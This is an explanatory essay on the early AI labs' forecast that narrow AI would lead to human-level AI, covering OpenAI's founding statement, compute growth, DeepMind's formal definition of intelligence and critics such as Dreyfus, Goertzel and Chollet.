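# The early AI labs' forecast that narrow AI would grow into human-level AI

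## What OpenAI's founders claimed in 2015

In December 2015 the founders of OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company, described the artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the day as "impressive but narrow", meaning that each did one kind of task well and could not do others. They expected researchers to keep removing these limits, and wrote that "in the extreme case" AI would match people on "virtually every intellectual task", but gave no date. DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in 2014, worked from similar reasoning. Researchers have argued ever since over whether success at narrow tasks leads to general intelligence.

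OpenAI (2015) made the forecast in a few sentences of its founding statement, *Introducing OpenAI*, published on 11 December. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, signed the statement along with OpenAI itself. Fan (2015) reported in *Inside OpenAI* that the team made the announcement at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Montreal, a leading meeting of machine-learning researchers. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were the co-chairs. The donors had committed $1 billion, but The Decoder later reported that less than $45 million had arrived from Musk and a little over $90 million from the other donors.

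The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*, a news story of the same day, presented the passage about narrow capabilities as the reason for the company's existence. The wording of that passage has not changed since. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on the day, and the forecast in it is identical to the one on OpenAI's website now. (Another sentence does differ. The release wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", and OpenAI's current copy does not have the word "safely".)

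### What AI could and could not do

Most of the AI results that impressed people in 2015 came from deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on data instead of writing rules by hand. A neural network is a large set of simple numerical units with adjustable connections between them. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network gives good answers for inputs it was not trained on.

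In June 2018, Brockman gave Congress a dated list of the results in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*. Accuracy on a standard image classification test rose from 75% in 2011, before neural networks became the dominant method, to about 98% in 2017, compared with about 95% for people. Speech recognition had barely worked on automated phone lines but came to run well on smartphones. Researchers developed neural translation in 2014, and Google Translate switched to it in 2016.

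Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) described a network that learned within hours to play Atari video games better than people. It received only the contents of the screen and the goal of raising the score, with no prior knowledge of aliens, bullets, left or right. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the magazine.

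None of these systems could hold a conversation or do a task other than its own. OpenAI's founders knew this. In a February 2016 email, which OpenAI (2024) released during its legal dispute with Musk, Sutskever told Musk that the field was "doing pretty badly with language". He also listed learning without labelled examples, carrying skill from one task to another, and continuing to learn over a lifetime as unsolved problems that stood between AI and human level. In July 2017 he predicted that convincing chatbots would arrive within three years. One of the missing ideas he named that month was how to teach a single system to count, then to multiply, then to solve word problems, with each lesson building on the last.

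### From chess to deep learning

The founders began their argument with an old disappointment rather than with these successes. In the early days of AI, they wrote, people had expected that solving certain tasks, such as chess, would reveal the algorithms behind human-level intelligence.

It was reasonable to pin such hopes on chess, since strong play seems to require planning and judgement. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. He also wrote a chess program with his colleagues Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, and they meant it to imitate the way human grandmasters play, according to Dr. Dobb's. A program that won this way might have taught researchers something about thinking.

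The program that finally beat the world champion, IBM's Deep Blue, relied on search instead. It defeated Garry Kasparov in May 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction, with the help of 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. A search program lists the legal moves in a position, then the opponent's replies to each, then the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line with a formula for good chess positions, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest answers. Playing perfectly this way would mean examining some 10^120 games, far more than any computer could, so a good program has to search fast, cut off hopeless lines and score positions well. A formula for scoring chess positions is no use for translating a sentence. The founders wrote that the solution to each such task had proved "much less general than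 people were hoping".

Deep learning, the founders wrote, was a different kind of surprise because researchers no longer had to write a new algorithm by hand for each problem. Instead, they designed a network that could turn into many different algorithms, depending on the data it learned from. This technique had set records in object recognition, translation and speech recognition. In their forecast, the founders wrote that it seemed "we'll keep whittling away" at the constraints on AI systems. These constraints are limits that keep a system narrow, such as needing labelled data or a separate model for each task.

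A sceptic can also use the chess example, to argue that image recognition is another hard task whose solution will lead to little else. Critics call the error they see here the first-step fallacy, which means treating any success on a limited task as a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. The founders had a good reply, because deep learning had succeeded at several kinds of task, while Deep Blue's search methods had never also succeeded at vision and speech. But the range of tasks was narrower than the founders' list suggests. They grouped object recognition, translation and speech together as "pattern recognition problems", and beyond these they claimed only first glimpses of computers that might create or dream.

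### Four claims in one passage

The forecast and the sentences around it contain four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest:

- The trend: researchers will keep removing the constraints on AI systems.
- The endpoint: in the extreme case, AI will reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task.
- The date: AI's history has been so surprising that nobody can easily predict when this will happen.
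- The institution: when human-level AI does come within reach, the world will need a leading research institution that puts a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

Many experts at the time agreed that AI was advancing but doubted that this progress would lead to human-level AI. In 2016 the White House asked for public comments on AI and then issued a report. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, reprints parts of both. Sven Koenig, writing on behalf of an association of AI researchers, granted that AI had made steady progress but said that superhuman, broadly intelligent machines were decades away and might never exist. The White House committee wrote of a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and held that decades of attempts to cross it by expanding narrow systems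 had made little headway.

The endpoint claim is also ambiguous. "In the extreme case" could mean that continuing to remove constraints would eventually lead to human-level AI, or that human-level AI is the most extreme of several possible outcomes, and progress could stop well short of it.

Different evidence bears on each reading. If the claim is that the trend leads to human-level AI, its defenders have to show constraints falling across the whole range of intellectual tasks. A constraint that resisted every attempt to remove it would count heavily against this view, but slow progress alone would not, since the founders set no deadline. If the claim is only that human-level AI is the most extreme possibility, even a permanent stall halfway would not refute it. A critic would need an argument that no machine can do what people do. A system that matched people on virtually every intellectual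 task would confirm the claim on either reading.

The founders wrote as though human-level AI would eventually arrive. They said that AI systems "will reach" human performance, and three sentences later they discussed what would matter "when", rather than "if", human-level AI came within reach. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member, told Fan in an interview that week that getting to general AI was mostly a question of when. Yet he also thought that the field might be missing something different in kind, and that improving the existing systems would not be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Sutskever likewise wrote in a February 2016 email that researchers still lacked key ideas. "Whittling away" therefore has to include inventing new methods as well as refining old ones. This makes the trend more believable but also harder to disprove, since almost any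 advance would count as whittling.

The founders were more open about dates in private than in public. In July 2017, Sutskever gave Musk a rough schedule in which computers might be powerful enough in as little as four years, and finding the right algorithm might take another two to four years.

The case for a new institution required the least evidence, because it works even if human-level AI is merely possible, provided the stakes are high enough. The founders said that the potential benefit and the potential damage were equally hard to imagine. Karpathy made the argument to Fan by supposing a 1% chance of something groundbreaking and multiplying it by the consequences of a few for-profit companies holding a monopoly on the technology. One could therefore support the founding of OpenAI while thinking its forecast would probably fail, so the founding of a well-funded laboratory is weak evidence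 that its founders were sure of the forecast.

### General methods and general systems

The founding statement does not distinguish between two meanings of "general". A general method is a learning technique that researchers can use to train separate systems for many different tasks, while a general system is a single trained system that can do many different tasks.

Deep learning in 2015 was a general method. Researchers could use it to train an image classifier on labelled photographs and a speech recogniser on recordings, but these were separate networks, and the classifier could not transcribe speech. A present-day chatbot such as ChatGPT is a general system because the same trained model can translate a letter, correct a computer program and explain a legal term without retraining.

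When the White House asked researchers in 2016 how to recognise that general AI was approaching, some distinguished between a more general system and a more general method, either of which could appear without the other. One answer, as MIRI reprints it, was to watch for a single system that handles a wider and wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a housecleaning robot that does all the routine chores as well as a person. Another was to watch for a single method that handles a range of applications that previously needed several methods.

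The longest step in the founders' reasoning was from their evidence, a method that had worked in one domain after another, to systems that do virtually everything. Someone would have to combine the separate skills in one system or find a way for a system to learn new skills as it needed them, and in 2015 nobody had shown how to do either.

Brockman returned to the subject in 2018 and set out the founders' fuller argument to two House subcommittees. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a briefing memo for the hearing, lists the difference between narrow and general intelligence among the topics members would learn about. Brockman told them that systems differ in competence, or how hard a task they can manage, as well as in the number of tasks they can do. His main example of generality, however, was still a general method. He said that a system that can learn to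 recognise images could also learn to recognise speech.

### How the target moved

In the founding statement, "human-level AI" evidently means AI that matches human performance on virtually every intellectual task. The term that replaced it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has several definitions. The White House committee's 2016 definition was close to the founders' idea: a system at least as advanced as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". OpenAI had adopted the term by the time it had 60 employees, when its About page gave its mission as building safe AGI but didn't define AGI. This was probably in late 2017, since Sutskever counted 55 employees that July.

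The definition came with OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles still on its website. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the new wording on 10 April. Two months later, Brockman gave Congress examples of such work, including starting companies, making business deals and writing books.

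The 2018 target is easier in one respect, since it requires only "most" rather than "virtually every", but systems now have to outperform people instead of just matching them, and do so with a high degree of autonomy. A program that equalled a good lawyer on every legal question, but needed a lawyer to direct each step, would make progress toward the 2015 target but little toward the 2018 one.

The kind of task changed as well, from intellectual tasks in the 2015 founding statement to economically valuable work in the Charter. Solving a crossword for pleasure is an intellectual task, but hardly anyone pays for it, so it counts only under the founding statement. Repairing a leaking pipe is mostly manual work that people pay for, which the Charter covers and the founding statement doesn't. An AI with no body could in principle fully meet the founding statement's standard. However intelligent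 it was, though, it could meet the Charter's only if enough of the economy's valuable work didn't require a body.

OpenAI has kept adjusting the wording of its AGI definition. In *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), Brockman and Sutskever repeated the economic definition with "automated" in place of "highly autonomous", and said again that it was hard to know how far away AGI was. OpenAI's later page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans" and drops the reference to the economy. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman restated the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

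## The founders' case for a gradual path from narrow to human-level AI

The founding statement barely argued for its forecast. Most of the argument came later from Brockman, who testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2016 and to the House in June 2018, and who wrote an essay on OpenAI's mission with Sutskever in 2019. Brockman gave the fullest version to the House. Its steps, put in order, are:

1. Today's AI is "all based on one core technique", the artificial neural network, whereas people wrote earlier programs by hand to solve one specific problem each.
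2. Neural networks can do more as they grow, and those of 2018 still had a lot of room to grow.
3. To solve harder problems, researchers have ended up building "increasingly general learning systems", because they let the machine learn more for itself and supply less of the knowledge.
4. Generality is a matter of degree, and AGI is "even further along the spectrum" than future systems that could design drugs or run experiments.
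5. The computing power that goes into training is growing far faster than Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, and data is becoming less of a bottleneck.

AGI could arrive sooner than most people expect, and it is "unwise to be too confident in either direction" about whether more computing power and near-term improvements in algorithms will be enough to achieve it.

This conclusion is more cautious than the 2015 forecast. Someone who accepts it can't be certain that AGI is far away, but doesn't have to expect it soon. Brockman was just as open about his uncertainty with VentureBeat, a technology news site, shortly before the House hearing. He said that everything OpenAI had made so far used simple ideas, and that he did not know whether these were the right ones or would break down.

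The argument also needs a premise that Brockman left out of his testimony, that a machine can in principle do whatever a human mind does. Brockman and Sutskever supplied it in their essay by citing the conjecture on which researchers founded the field of AI in the 1950s, that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

### Why earlier failures did not discourage them

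In *Statement of Greg Brockman* (2016), Brockman warned senators that advanced AI "has seemed just around the corner for decades". He attributed the repeated disappointments to computers that were too small.

Brockman set this out at length in *Greg Brockman*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from soon after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019. When the perceptron, one of the earliest neural networks, appeared in the late 1950s, newspapers reported that it would one day recognise people and translate speech. It could do neither, critics spent ten years discrediting the approach, and the funding dried up. People usually credit a new training algorithm for the return of neural networks in the 1980s, but Brockman credited cheaper computers. Even then, researchers were running networks of about 20 artificial neurons, too few to learn much. The approach became the best way to solve real problems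 only in 2012.

Sutskever had made a stronger version of this argument to Musk in July 2017. He wrote that slow computers might explain all the past failures, just as physicists could never work out the laws of nature with too small a particle accelerator. He expected researchers to find the missing algorithms once they had enough hardware to run the experiments.

This fits the history of neural networks well. Researchers devised the form of the 2018 networks in the 1980s, so the field had not been lacking the basic idea. It fits chess badly, because IBM got enough computing power to win and still learned little about intelligence. And whatever held back image recognition until 2012 was not necessarily holding back reasoning in 2018. Brockman agreed with this last point, telling the podcast that scaling up the existing systems would not necessarily produce AGI because there were "missing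 ideas", including how to get a system to reason.

### From a general method to a general system

Most of the premises are about a general method. People build AI with one technique, which works better as networks get larger, and researchers now leave more for the system to learn. The premise about growing computing power is also about the method, because more computing power lets researchers train larger networks for whatever task they choose. Only the premise about the spectrum is about general systems, because AGI, as OpenAI defines it, must do most valuable work itself.

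The argument uses "general" in two senses, one for methods and one for systems. Brockman said that harder problems had led to more general learners, meaning that people were supplying less of the knowledge. He also placed AGI further along the spectrum of generality, meaning that it would do more kinds of work. But a system can need less help from people without doing more kinds of work. Neural translation systems learned from example texts, without the rules that human translators use, but could only translate.

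Brockman's other examples have the same gap. He said that the tools that made fake pictures of politicians could also make paintings or architectural plans, and that a translation system could learn any pair of languages "provided we have the training data". Each new use would still need its own training. He did not describe one trained system learning to do more and more unrelated tasks, which is what progress along the spectrum would look like.

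Brockman had been bolder in 2016, when he told the Senate, "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." He expected the general systems to have suites of capabilities and to improvise when they ran into trouble. But the progress he reported was on set tasks. In a 2004 contest for self-driving cars, the best entrant covered seven miles of a 150-mile desert course, and three years later six of eleven teams completed an urban course. Stanford researchers launched an image recognition contest in 2010 that was beyond any existing system, and by 2012 a neural network had won it and started the current boom. Brockman used these examples to persuade the government to fund more contests. They support that case well, but as evidence for the forecast they show only that researchers can improve quickly on a task once someone has set it.

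By 2019 the claim had become milder. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that recent progress made it "reasonable to start taking AGI seriously". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brockman named three properties of deep learning that gave him hope. It was general, because a few tools worked for speech, translation and games. It was competent, because a neural network could replace 40 years of research on computer vision and do better. It was scalable, because larger networks with more data and computing power kept working better. He thought these were essential parts of building general intelligence.

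OpenAI had a plan for getting from the method to a general system. In December 2016 it released Universe, software that let a learning program use games and other applications as a person does, by looking at a screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers* quoted the company's aim of training "a single agent" on any task a person can do with a computer. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the most important product would be algorithms that learn from many domains and apply the experience to a new problem. Such an algorithm would have been good evidence for the forecast, but Brockman did not report one when he testified eighteen months later.

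His best evidence in 2018 was probably the first GPT model, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just released. It learned from an open collection of books, and researchers could adapt the same trained network to several language tasks with a little extra training for each. He cited it for a different reason, to show that AI was becoming less dependent on labelled data.

### The growth of computing power

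Brockman took his figures for computing power, or compute, from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*. It estimates how much compute researchers used to train well-known systems that were especially demanding for their time. AlexNet, the image classifier that Sutskever helped build in 2012, trained for five or six days on two graphics chips. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute. OpenAI estimated that the compute used to train such systems doubled every 3.5 months, and later revised the figure to 3.4.

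A 300,000-fold rise takes slightly more than 18 doublings, since 18 doublings multiply a quantity by about 262,000. At 3.5 months per doubling, that comes to about 64 months. With the 18-month doubling time that Brockman used for Moore's law, the same period would allow about three and a half doublings, or a roughly 12-fold rise. He gave Congress both figures and called the period six years, although 64 months is closer to five. He told VentureBeat that the 300,000-fold rise was like a phone battery's life going from one day to 800 years.

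The 300,000-fold rise came partly from using more chips, so comparing it with Moore's law, which describes improvements in the chips themselves, overstates the technical progress. OpenAI attributed the trend mainly to researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Cost would eventually limit this growth, but the limit looked distant because the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million, while the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware.

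More compute also helps the argument only if it makes systems more general, but OpenAI claimed only that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably "within many current domains". That covers better translation and better Go, but not one system that does both. OpenAI also listed important results that had needed little compute, including the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most chatbots now use. By OpenAI's estimates, training it took roughly 1/20,000 of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero. So an idea that did much to make language systems general took little compute to try, although researchers later used enormous amounts to exploit it.

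Compute has kept growing since, at about half the yearly rate that OpenAI reported. *Trends in AI*, a set of figures from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the growth for leading language models at 5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, for a total rise of about 10,000-fold in a little under six years. Over the same period, OpenAI's rate of 10 times a year would have produced a rise of about 500,000-fold, and Moore's law about 14-fold.

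OpenAI's rate may never have been typical of the wider field, since Epoch AI found growth of only about 4 times a year among notable models between 2010 and 2022. Growth was similar over a longer period. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations to train, by OpenAI's count. Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, the most of any training run that Epoch AI lists. That is a billionfold increase in thirteen years, or about 5 times a year.

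The premise about computing power has therefore held up well. Brockman told the House that large yearly increases were possible for at least five more years, and they have continued for eight. But one source of the growth may soon run out. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worth the time. Developers are on course to reach that length around 2027, after which they would need to add chips faster to sustain the same growth.

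### DeepMind's version

DeepMind's founders started from a definition of intelligence rather than a trend. According to TIME, Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman set up the company in 2010 to solve intelligence by developing AGI, and then to use AGI to solve humanity's problems. Legg had already defined intelligence with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) reviews definitions by psychologists and draws a general one from them: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

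An agent can be a person or a program. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it returns observations and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will change its guess, while a program that always guesses one will keep losing.

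The formula that Legg and Hutter built from this definition adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- μ is one of these environments, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them.
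- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, which is a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

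There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. With these weights, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

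A chess program scores low on this measure however well it plays, because it can earn reward in very few environments. Legg and Hutter wrote that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Legg and Hutter thus treat generality as a matter of degree, as Brockman does, but they define it exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes their scale as running from the simplest reactive agents up to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score. The paper also notes that nobody can use the measure directly to evaluate a real system, because the weights cannot be calculated exactly without a general procedure for finding the shortest program that describes an environment, and no such procedure exists.

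The choice of weights is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. This matters for human-level AI because people work in complicated environments. A description of everything a lawyer deals with would be extremely long, so legal work would hardly affect the score, and a machine could score very well while being very bad at legal work.

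Games suited DeepMind's approach because each one is a small environment with its own reward. The Atari program was an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense, with the screen as its observations and the score as its reward. It could even count as a general agent, although DeepMind trained it afresh for each game, because in their formula an agent enters each environment with no memory of the others. A learning algorithm that masters fifty games separately is therefore one agent that succeeds in fifty environments. DeepMind also used the techniques to make Google's data centres more efficient, as Brockman told the Senate.

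The two companies' reasoning differs mainly in how it connects a general method to a general system. OpenAI's founders needed to explain how the first would lead to the second. On Legg and Hutter's definition, a good enough general method already is a generally intelligent agent, and what remains is to make it learn faster and cope with harder environments. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter wrote that they wanted to achieve in machines a flexible capacity to succeed at many kinds of problem. DeepMind therefore set out to build a general learner from the beginning and used narrow tasks to test it, while OpenAI's founding statement extrapolated from the narrow successes of others.

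DeepMind's definition does not remove the practical difficulty that an algorithm that had to learn every task from nothing would be far too slow for most human work, whereas people come to a new task with a lifetime of experience. The definition also does not show that a gradual path to human-level AI exists. Legg and Hutter's formula ranks a scientist far above an Atari program, but improvements to the program might eventually stop bringing it any closer to the scientist.

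### What the founders stood to gain

OpenAI's founders had reasons to publish a bold forecast whether or not it was true, and their emails with Musk show some of them. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, which might attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. In June he described the project's mission as creating the first general AI.

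The founders wrote the December announcement largely for the researchers they hoped to hire. Three days before it appeared, Musk told Altman that its whole point was to attract top talent. He had also asked for a funding figure of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Money was also a motive later, when Brockman and Sutskever published their essay about taking AGI seriously on the day OpenAI announced a new legal structure for raising capital.

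These motives affect how much weight the founders' word deserves, though they do not make the forecast false. An outsider in 2015 could reasonably have thought that leading researchers would know better than anyone whether human-level AI was achievable, but should have trusted the announcement somewhat less on learning that it was also a recruitment advertisement.

The emails also contain evidence that the founders meant it. If the forecast had been only a sales pitch, they would probably have been more doubtful in private. Yet Altman treated the arrival of AI as close to inevitable seven months before there was a company to promote, and it would have made little sense to race Google to something he did not expect anyone to build. Sutskever's private schedule of 2017 was bolder than the public statement. (Both men were writing to the person they hoped would pay for the work, so these emails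 are not neutral either.)

The pay that the researchers gave up is better evidence of what they believed. According to an email from Brockman in February 2016, OpenAI paid its founding team a salary of $275,000 plus some stock, while Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. People who accept a pay cut like that probably believe in the project, though they may still be wrong about it. Brockman also volunteered the weak points of his own case, including AI's record of disappointment and the ideas that were still missing, which counts in his favour.

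The founders affected one of the premises, the growth in training compute, by spreading the expectation of human-level AI. Compute grew quickly partly because people were willing to pay for more chips, and investors who expected human-level AI had more reason to pay. Whether larger networks would also become more general was a technical question, and many researchers thought they would not.

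## The case that narrow success is not progress toward general intelligence

AI researchers had made forecasts like OpenAI's long before 2015, so critics already had an answer to them. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that some machines could already think, learn and create. He expected the range of problems they could handle to become "co-extensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In 2015 OpenAI's founders made almost the same claim about a different kind of program, using the phrase "virtually every intellectual task".

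In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the American research institute RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted Simon's forecast and compared it with what AI programs had done since. He thought the early successes had misled almost everyone.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus found a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" across the field. Translation was his clearest case. By 1954 researchers had a mechanical dictionary that replaced words and phrases one at a time with their equivalents in another language. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years, but the programs still could not translate well.

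The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quoted, said people thought a working system was close because researchers had quickly solved many of the problems. But these were the easiest ones, and the few that remained were so hard that most of the work might still lie ahead.

Geometry followed the same pattern. In 1959 Herbert Gelernter had a program that could prove some school theorems, including one about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle. A reviewer praised that proof as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that it was credited to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were still not doing so by 1965.

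Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for this kind of mistake. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) listed it first among four fallacies she blames for overconfident predictions about AI. She quotes Dreyfus's later definition of it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" toward AI since their first programs, and that even a trivial advance therefore brings them closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

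Mitchell found that people had also described the impressive results of Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as steps toward something much more general. Like Dreyfus, she thinks common sense is the obstacle they overlook. In the 1980s, for instance, companies built "expert systems" out of rules that specialists had written down. The systems often failed in unfamiliar situations, because the specialists also relied on a great deal of knowledge they were not aware of using and so never wrote down.

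Mitchell's claim is fairly modest. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises it as the view that narrow and general intelligence may differ significantly, and that advances in narrow intelligence "may not apply" to general intelligence.

### Whether there is a ceiling

An argument that commits the first-step fallacy can still have a true conclusion. Early success does not guarantee that progress will continue to the end, but it does not suggest that progress will stop either. OpenAI's founders had already accepted that there was no guarantee, since they opened with chess as an example of a success that did not lead to general intelligence. They needed a reason to think that deep learning was different, and the critics needed a reason to think that it was not.

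The monkey comparison leaves out this second part. It is convincing because everyone knows how tall trees are and how far away the moon is. A monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree has covered less than a ten-millionth of the distance, and no tree could take it much further. Nobody has measured intelligence in a comparable way, so a critic who uses the comparison has to show separately that deep learning has a limit.

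Dreyfus did try to show this for the programs of his own day. He argued that people solve problems partly by being vaguely aware of things they are not attending to, by telling the essential features of a situation from the accidental ones, and by tolerating ambiguity, and that a digital computer following explicit rules could do none of these. He thought real progress on tasks that needed these abilities would require computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

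Deep learning partly escapes this argument, because neural networks loosely imitate the brain and do not follow rules written by people. But they still run on digital computers, which Dreyfus thought unsuitable. *Toward the Starting Line* (Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie, 2017) notes that neural network researchers received Dreyfus's views more warmly than researchers who worked with symbols and rules.

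Critics have also underestimated what an approach could do. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the perceptron of the 1950s could solve only a very limited range of problems. Their result was correct, but critics mistook it for a limit on neural networks in general, and networks with more layers later got past it.

Computers did learn to translate well, about sixty years after the mechanical dictionary. But the systems that succeeded learned from examples and owed little to the dictionary. Bar-Hillel was right that the early researchers were nowhere near the goal, and improving their programs year by year would probably not have got them there.

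### A difference in kind

Critics can argue that general intelligence is a different kind of thing, which researchers have to work on directly, without proving that there is a limit to what narrow AI can do. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI by using it as the title of a 2005 book, holds this view. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) restates his "core AGI hypothesis", which he named in 2014. It holds that creating systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating narrower ones.

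If this is true, even many narrow successes need not lead to general intelligence. Most researchers in the community around the AGI conferences, which began in 2006, have worked from some version of the hypothesis. Goertzel says that people drawn to AGI by deep learning more often expect existing systems to reach it step by step.

He considered a system narrow if a person usually has to reprogram it when the task or the setting changes slightly. Language models did not fit this description well, since they cope with many kinds of change, so he proposed the term "closed-scope" for them. In his view, a language model can do many of the tasks that people have demonstrated on the Internet, a wider range than any one person can manage, but it cannot go far beyond them. He argued that people can, since the Internet is full of tasks that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago.

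This example compares one system with all of humanity over a century. Few individuals invent a new field of work, and the goal in the founding statement was only human performance on intellectual tasks. Goertzel also says that individual people adapt far better than language models, which is the relevant comparison, but the history of the Internet doesn't support that claim.

His predictions are also a reason for caution. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had shown how to achieve abstract reasoning or complex language processing with systems like neural networks alone. By 2023 he acknowledged that this was no longer entirely true, because language models handled complex language well. He also has a stake in the question, as a designer of OpenCog, a rival approach that combines neural networks with other methods.

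Goertzel makes a larger concession if human-level AI is defined as AI that could automate most of the work people do for pay, a definition that resembles the one in OpenAI's Charter. He wrote that a language model with a moderately better grasp of reality, and suitable connections to the outside world, could come "quite close" to that standard. His claim of a difference in kind is therefore an objection to only some versions of the forecast, because a machine might do most paid work and still lack the open-ended intelligence he has in mind.

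Alpcan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They asked whether ordinary, incremental AI research could "erode the mountain of AGI", much as the founders had written of whittling away at constraints. They answered no, because researchers had no precise account of the qualities they wanted, such as creativity and autonomy, and so could not tell which direction to take. They thought incremental progress would begin once somebody found a good starting point.

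The same paper also conjectures that lifeless matter, living things and every type of intelligence lie on one continuous spectrum. This is consistent with the rest of its argument, because simple and complex minds could differ only by degree even if the particular improvements that engineers make don't lead toward the complex ones. So the founders cannot establish their case just by showing that intelligence comes in degrees, a point Brockman's testimony treated as an important part of it.

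Some people who study intelligence would not draw a sharp line between narrow and general intelligence. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, treated intelligence as acquiring rules and representations that help to solve problems. He was more willing than the other speakers to call a system intelligent if it was good at only one thing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the opposite view, defining intelligence as knowing "what to do when you don't know what to do".

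### Skill without efficient learning

Dennett's definition is close to the one that the AI researcher François Chollet had made precise two years earlier in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Four things go into his measure:

- the scope, meaning the range of tasks on which the system is judged
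- the priors, meaning what the system knew before it started
- the experience, meaning how much practice it had
- the generalisation difficulty, meaning roughly how far the practice falls short of preparing it for the test.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed.

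Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge of cards and learn a new card game until each wins 60% of its games. The first needs a million practice games and the second needs 50. They are equally skilled, but the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure because it learned with much less practice. A third program also wins 60% of its games, without any practice, because its programmer wrote a winning strategy into it. Its score is zero because it learned nothing.

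If somebody then changes the rules so that low cards beat high ones, the first program might need another million games to recover, while the second might need a few dozen. The third will keep losing until its programmer updates it.

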